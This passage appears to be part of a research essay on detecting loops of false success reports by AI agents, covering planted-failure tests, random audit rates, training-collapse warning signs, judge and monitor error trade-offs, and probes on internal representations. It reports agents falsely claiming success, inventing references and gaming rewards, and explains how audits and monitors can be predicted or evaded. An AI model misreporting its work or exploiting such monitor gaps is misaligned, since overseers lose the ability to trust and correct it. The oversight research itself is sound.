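### Whether any of these cases is a self-confirming loop

None of these observations meets all four conditions. The Transluce sessions contain false reports across many users, but the records don't cover what happened afterwards, so they can't show whether a false report led to less checking and then to more false reports. In Anthropic's index, an AI judges AI work, but the index doesn't establish that any report was false.

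Greenblatt's parallel attempts come closest to a self-confirming loop. The reports were sometimes false, and a reviewer's verdict could decide which attempt continued. He saw the pattern on several kinds of task, but he was the only observer and mainly used two models from one developer. The loop was also not very stable, because a plain question could end it. Once, he had a model merge several attempts at a problem, and it did not point out that one of them got its good results by cheating. He spent time refining the combination before he asked about it, and the model told him at once. In a fully automated project, there may be nobody to ask.

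## Ways to detect a loop of false good reports

Most ways of detecting a loop of false good reports test whether the reports change when the facts do. An agent that reports success after both successes and failures fails this test, no matter how often it is right. The test requires some known failures and someone who can recognise them without the agent's help. An overseer may have neither once a loop has reduced checking.

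### Comparing reports with the facts

Suppose that two agents each complete 90 of 100 tasks. Agent A reports "fine" every time, while agent B sometimes reports a fault:

| | A reports "fine" | A reports "faulty" | B reports "fine" | B reports "faulty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 successful tasks | 90 | 0 | 77 | 13 |
| 10 failed tasks | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

A's reports are 90% accurate and B's are 85% accurate, but only B's help predict failure. When A reports "fine", the chance of failure stays at 10%. When B reports "fine", it falls to 2 in 79 (2.5%), and when B reports a fault, it rises to 8 in 21 (38%).

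AUROC exposes the difference. For A, a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure always carry the same report. The measure counts such ties as half, so A scores 0.5, the same as guessing. For a report with only two possible values, the formula is

AUROC = ½ × (1 + share of successes reported "fine" − share of failures reported "fine")

which gives B ½ × (1 + 0.856 − 0.2) = 0.83. If A's work improved until 99% of its tasks succeeded, its reports would become 99% accurate and its AUROC would still be 0.5. A developer who tracks only accuracy could take this for an improvement in the reports.

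A good AUROC can also mislead. If an agent admits failure mostly on long tasks, and long tasks fail more often, its reports would correlate with the actual outcomes even if the agent never looked at its results. A stricter test keeps the task the same and changes only the outcome.

### Planting failures

An overseer who has no known failures can create some. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, gave agents five kinds of task that nobody could have completed as requested:

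- The tool for reading the required document returned only errors.
- The document opened normally but did not contain the answer.
- The document was irrelevant, but a file with a similar name in the same folder held tempting material.
- The agent could find traces of the document online but could not download it.
- The document did not exist.

With this design, the truth is known before the agent starts, so the annotators only had to decide whether the final report claimed success. They counted a report as honest if it disclosed that the source was missing or that the answer came from somewhere else. In one task, the agent had to identify three legal trends in a PDF that contained only a short string of random characters. Gemma3-12B replied only that it had generated and saved its report. Qwen3-14B also wrote a report, but said in it that the analysis was based on general trends, not the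 document.

The agent software's standard instructions include a line telling the agent not to give up. With these instructions, Qwen3-8B claimed success in 81% of its runs on these tasks, and Gemma3-12B did so in 58%. Removing the line made little difference (74% and 58%), but replacing it with a request to report limitations truthfully lowered the rates to 33% and 38%.

Reports are much easier to judge when the judge knows the facts. After Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, that the tasks were impossible, it agreed with the human labels on 564 of 584 reports. The judges Advani tested had to work out for themselves whether the agent had succeeded, and they did far worse.

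A test that plants failures also needs comparable tasks that can succeed. If every task is impossible, an agent that always admits failure gets a perfect score, although its reports are as uninformative as those of an agent that always reports success. Xu and colleagues therefore added solvable tasks written by another model. Running each task twice, once with a working file and once with a broken one, would have been a closer comparison.

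Planting failures to see whether an agent reports them would miss a loop that depends on faults the designer did not think of. A missing file is also easier to notice than a misread one, so an agent may report planted failures honestly and still overlook natural ones. An agent that can recognise a test may also report honestly only during tests.

### Fixing the success condition beforehand

For ordinary work, an overseer can write down what would count as success before the agent begins, and later check that condition against the actual state. For example, the condition could be that the shop's database contains the order. Checking only that the agent's summary describes the order would not be enough, because the agent can meet that condition by writing a sentence. Setting the condition early matters because a report can change what people think they asked for, as the sixteen invented design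 decisions in the Transluce study could have done.

A check of the final state can still miss cases where the agent reached that state in the wrong way. Advani reports that Cao and colleagues examined customer-service runs that a benchmark had counted as successes and found that between 27% and 78% of them violated the required procedure, for example by skipping a policy check. A loop of false reports about how the agent worked would therefore pass a check of the final state.

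### How many random audits are enough

An overseer can estimate how often an agent's ordinary all-clear reports are false by checking a random sample of them against ground truth. If 5% are false, the chance that 60 sampled reports are all true is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so finding no false reports in a sample of 60 is good evidence that the rate is below 5%.

Sixty audits that find no false good reports are poor evidence that the rate of such reports is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, 60 audits would find none 55% of the time, and it takes 299 audits to bring the chance of finding none below 5%. The number of audits needed is roughly three divided by the rate the overseer wants to detect.

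The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every false report they check. If they overlook half of them, 60 audits have about a 22% chance of finding none, instead of 4.6%. An auditor who only rereads the agent's summary will overlook nearly all of them, so more audits of this kind would help little. The sample also has to be random. An overseer who inspects only reports that sound doubtful will miss the confident ones, which sustain the loop.

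The overseer should also set the number of audits in advance, because cutting it after a run of clean results is one way a loop becomes self-confirming.

A fast filter can make audits more productive. Advani's word-counting program gave each customer-service run a suspicion score. People who reviewed the 10% of runs with the highest scores would find 72% of the false successes, though half of the runs they reviewed would be false alarms. If they used the best language-model judge to choose the same number of runs, they would find 13%, barely more than the 10% they would find on average by choosing at random. The program takes about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

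However, the program learned its clues from labelled examples, and they worked less well on a different type of task. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 new labelled examples of each kind brought it back to around 0.8. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions in the confident style of completed work changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. A filter like this would miss a loop in which false reports no longer look like the ones it learned from, so some audits should remain random.

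### The audit rate that makes honesty pay

If an agent learns from the results of audits, they can also remove its reason for making false reports. Suppose that honesty earns r on average, and that a false report earns 1 if nobody audits it and −L if somebody does. If the overseer audits a share p of all reports, a false report earns on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − p(1 + L)

Honesty earns more when r is greater than this, which means

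p > (1 − r)/(1 + L)

With r = 0.7 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.3/2, or 15%.

The right value of r depends on when the agent makes its choice. A value of 0.7 suits an agent that settles on one way of working for all its tasks and completes 70% of them honestly. But an agent that already knows it has failed a particular task may earn nothing by admitting it. For that decision r is 0, and the threshold is much higher:

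| Penalty L | Audit rate needed if honesty earns 0.7 | Audit rate needed if an admission earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 9 | 3% | 10% |
| 19 | 1.5% | 5% |

An overseer who audits 15% of reports with a penalty of 1 might therefore believe that honesty is the agent's better option, while the agent still gains by hiding each failure it notices. Rewarding honest admissions of failure would help. A reward of 0.5 lowers the threshold in the top right corner from 50% to 25%. This reward must stay well below the reward for success, or the agent gains a reason to fail on purpose.

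These figures hold only if audits are accurate. If an audit catches only half of the false reports, the required rate doubles, from 15% to 30% in the first example.

Audits are reliable only if the agent can't predict which reports somebody will check. Suppose an overseer audits every programming task and no research summaries. An agent that has learned this pattern can report honestly on programs and falsely on summaries, and the audits will find no false reports, whatever share of all reports they cover.

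The threshold concerns incentives, so it has less effect on honest mistakes. A penalty may teach an agent to check its work more carefully, but that helps only with faults that checking can reveal. A model that is no longer being trained gets no reward from an audit and learns nothing from it, so audits can detect its false reports but not deter them.

### Warning signs during training

A developer can also detect a loop as it forms by testing the model during training on held-out questions, which the model doesn't train on and for which the developer has the answers. When a model trains on its own verdicts, the warning sign is that its reward keeps rising while its accuracy on these questions falls, as happened in Shafayat and colleagues' run on the DAPO problems. A rising reward alone isn't a warning, because the reward also rises in healthy training.

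As accuracy collapsed in that run, the model also suddenly moved further from its starting version. Developers can measure this distance without an answer key, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each word the trained model writes, they divide the probability it gives the word by the probability the starting model gave it, take the logarithm, and then average the results over many words. A word with a probability of 0.9 under the trained model and 0.3 under the starting model contributes log 3, or about 1.1.

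A sudden jump in divergence is a more useful sign than any particular value. In experiments by He and colleagues, the run that collapsed, on 512 problems, had only about twice the divergence of the stable run on 32 problems. A developer using a threshold from another experiment could easily have missed that difference. Ordinary training with an answer key also changes a model, so divergence shows that the model has changed but not whether it got worse.

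Another sign that needs no answer key is a loss of variety across a model's answers to different questions. Repeated answers to the same question become more alike even in healthy training, because the model becomes more confident in correct answers. But if a model starts giving the same final answer to unrelated problems, it has almost certainly found a template that earns the reward.

Measuring the variety of a model's text may not reveal a collapse. In He and colleagues' runs, the model's word choice became more predictable as training on the majority vote continued. But Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote nearly random text before its template answer, so a developer who measured the randomness of whole responses might have concluded that the model was still exploring. Counting distinct final answers would have revealed the collapse.

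None of these signs would have exposed the loop in He and colleagues' run on 32 problems with wrong majority answers. Only the correct answers to the training problems revealed it. A developer therefore needs an answer key for a sample of the training questions as well as for held-out ones.

### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues also use collapse as a test that a developer can run in advance. They train a model on its own majority votes, with settings that speed up collapse, and record the step at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1%, called the Model Collapse Step. Reward accuracy is the share of the model's self-made rewards that match the rewards an answer key would give.

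He and colleagues use how late a model collapses to predict how much it will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key, without running the full training. Across seven models, those that collapsed later in accelerated runs tended to gain more from the ordinary training. The accelerated runs took 662 steps and about 1.2 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.7 billion tokens for one pass of full training for each model. The ranking of the models stayed much the same when He and colleagues changed the number of samples per question and the amount of data in each update.

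The number can also serve as a stress test for self-confirming loops, since it indicates how soon a model's preference for its own answers outweighs its knowledge. It allows comparisons between models but doesn't predict when a planned run will fail. The same kind of training can last many times longer with gentler settings, so a result of step 150 doesn't mean that a planned run will be safe until then. Seven models is also a small sample.

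He et al. say the measure requires no ground truth, but they define it using reward accuracy, which nobody can calculate without knowing the right answers. A jump in divergence or a sudden loss of variety might mark the collapse instead, but they do not test whether either substitute would rank the models the same way.

The 1% threshold would trigger far too late to serve as an alarm during real training, because nearly every reward is wrong by then. The test would also miss loops that do not end in collapse and loops that form after training through an overseer's trust.

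### Second opinions

When checking reports against ground truth takes too much time or money, developers often have another AI instance judge them. A new conversation with the same model removes self-attribution bias but keeps the model's blind spots, which a model from another developer may not share.

Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose each of three judges misses 30% of false reports. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same report only 2.7% of the time. If instead 15% of false reports get past every judge and the other misses are independent, all three miss about 15.5%, and a hundred such judges would still miss 15%. Confident closing phrases were a shared weakness of this kind among the judges in Advani's tests.

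More judges also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 20% of accurate reports and a single flag is enough to trigger a review, three independent judges together flag 49% of them. Requiring two flags reduces false alarms to about 10% but raises the share of false reports missed from 2.7% to 22%.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off across 22 language models. Each model was given a request and a response and judged whether the response contained misbehaviour. The benchmark has 1,505 requests, each with one bad and one acceptable response, so a monitor cannot do well just by recognising suspicious requests. The miss rate is the share of bad responses that a monitor lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags.

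Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. A straight line through the results gives

false alarm rate = 0.49 − 0.42 × miss rate

On this line, a monitor that misses 10% of bad responses wrongly flags 45% of good ones, and one that misses 70% wrongly flags 20%. The second monitor is not much better than one that flags at random, since its miss and false alarm rates add up to 90% and a random monitor's add up to 100%. The correlation between the two rates is only moderate (−0.54), and a few models, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, did comparatively well on both.

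False alarms matter more when false reports are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 all-clear reports are false, and that a monitor misses 10% of the false reports and wrongly flags 45% of the true ones. It would flag 45 false reports and about 428 true ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be mistaken. People who check these alarms may soon stop reading them, which would leave the false reports uncorrected.

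Detection also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. Monitors missed open safety violations least often and were worse at noticing when a hint in the prompt had swayed a response. The category closest to false good reports is specification gaming, in which a model makes its work look successful by exploiting a weakness in how someone will judge it. In one example, the prompt asks for a memo with three academic references and mentions that nobody will verify them, and the model invents all three. Results in this category varied widely between monitors.

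Requiring monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts reduced missed safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. It did little to help them detect responses that a hint had swayed, perhaps because no single passage contains the fault.

Training a monitor on known faults could make it worse at finding others. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to 0%, with few false alarms, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code, which was not in the training data, rose from 49% to 86%. Training on their full set of 153,581 examples, which also contained no specification gaming, left that miss rate at 70%. Training on answers that hints had swayed produced a monitor that flagged nearly everything, missing only 7% of specification gaming in code but also flagging 89% of the acceptable responses.

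The tested monitors were mostly inexpensive models, and newer ones may do better. But a stronger monitor would still have only the text to go on, and a message that announces a nonexistent refund may show no sign that anything is wrong. Second opinions would therefore miss loops in which the evidence never reaches the judge. They would also miss loops in which all the judges share a blind spot.

### Reading a model's internal representations

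MCAIR, the method that gives Xu and colleagues' paper its name, uses information that doesn't appear in the text. As a language model works, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. In Qwen3-14B, each list has 5,120 numbers. MCAIR records the list for the last piece of the input at each step, just before the model writes anything new, and then works as follows:

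1. It joins three lists from one layer. One comes from the first step and reflects the original request, one is an average of the two or three most recent steps, and one comes from the current step.
2. A "probe", a simple formula with learned weights, condenses these numbers into a risk between 0 and 1 that the agent will falsely claim success.
3. If the risk exceeds 0.5, the agent receives an instruction to pause the task and review what evidence it has actually obtained.
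4. Before the final report reaches the user, the system checks the risk again and can ask the agent for up to two revisions.

Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probes on 3,210 labelled runs by three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The agent falsely claimed success in 940 of these runs. On tasks outside the training set, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. The language-model judges, some of which saw the complete record of the run, reached 0.83 to 0.84 at best. The probes caught 83% to 88% of the false reports, and about a quarter of their alarms were mistaken.

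Part of this advantage may come from the labelled examples, which the judges did not have. Advani's word-counting program, which had no access to a model's internals, also outperformed judges after training on labels. Xu and colleagues compare MCAIR only with judges, so their results don't show how much the internal representations add.

The make-up of the data also raises the probes' scores. Every false report came from an impossible task, while 63% of the honest runs were successes on solvable ones. A probe that detected only whether a task was impossible would rank false reports above all of those successes and do no better than chance against the remaining 37% of honest runs. Its AUROC would be 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.82. The actual probes scored higher, so they must also have distinguished some agents about to claim success from agents about to admit failure. But 0.82 is a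 fairer baseline than 0.5 for judging how well they detect false reports in particular.

Probe performance on new kinds of task varied widely. When Xu and colleagues left all PDF tasks out of the training data, the probe for Qwen3-8B still scored 0.90 on them. When they left out web searches, it scored 0.50 on those. With a few dozen labelled web searches, the score rose to 0.84. A developer who moves a probe to a new kind of work without labelling any examples could therefore have a monitor that performs no better than chance.

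### What the correction step achieved

The automatic reviews reduced the rate of false reports by an average of 40.6 percentage points across two models and three sets of instructions. With the standard instructions, Qwen3-8B's rate on impossible tasks fell from 81% to 20% and Gemma3-12B's from 58% to 18%. MCAIR combined with the instruction to report limitations truthfully brought the rates down to 10% and 14%.

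All the tasks in this experiment were impossible, so an agent that gave up every time would have scored 0%. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the reviews also lead agents to abandon tasks they could have completed, or to deny real successes. Agents used 21% to 33% fewer tokens with MCAIR, partly because they stopped hopeless attempts earlier, but stopping earlier could be a disadvantage on solvable tasks.

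Two cases show how the method can fail. In one, a presentation was supposed to name the final ingredient in a puzzle about an alchemist's stone, but it contained only random filler. Qwen3-14B answered "Philosopher's Stone" without mentioning this, and the probe put the risk at 0.0004. The model may have guessed without registering that anything was wrong, which might have left little for the probe to find. In the other case, an agent could not obtain a report on the human genome and used a different document without disclosing it. The risk was still 0.89 after the last permitted revision, but the system returned the false report anyway. It would be better to pass cases to a person when the risk remains this high.

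MCAIR requires access to internal representations, which users of most commercial models do not have, and every model needs its own probe. Xu and colleagues also did not study agents trained to evade the monitor. This gap matters especially for self-confirming loops, because if a developer rewarded an agent for a low risk score, training would favour any internal state that the probe fails to flag, whether or not the agent's report was true. The low score would then be another good report that could be false. The same applies to text filters and judges, so a developer needs at least one detector whose results never affect training.

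### What remains without ground truth

Some work has no result anybody can check, such as an argument that a safety method will still work on a much more capable model. An overseer can't audit reports on such work, but can still test whether anything changes them.

An overseer can test an AI reviewer by inserting a known error into an argument and having the reviewer assess the original and altered versions in separate conversations. The overseer doesn't need to know whether the original is sound, because the altered version is worse either way. If the reviewer gives both versions the same high mark, it is not responding to the error. However, people can insert only errors they understand, and the dangerous ones may be those nobody has thought of.

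An overseer can also use contradictions to detect false approvals without knowing the right answers. Suppose the overseer collects 100 pairs of arguments, where the two arguments in each pair reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. At least 100 of the 200 arguments must be wrong. If a reviewer approves 190 of them, it rejects only ten, so it has approved at least 90 wrong ones.

A reviewer that always favours the same wrong conclusion would pass this test, because it never approves both sides. It might also notice every planted error. Peer prediction wouldn't expose it if the other reviewers shared its bias, and a confession could reveal the bias only if the model had noticed it. These tests can uncover a reviewer that approves almost everything, but not one with a consistent bias.

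The facts needed to check a report may also become available only later. An overseer can ask an AI system to use its conclusions to make predictions that can be checked within months, and record them before the outcome is known. This is slow, and a wrong conclusion may still yield correct short-term predictions. In the meantime, the developer can avoid using the unchecked report to decide what the next model trains on. This interrupts the feedback loop but doesn't verify the report.
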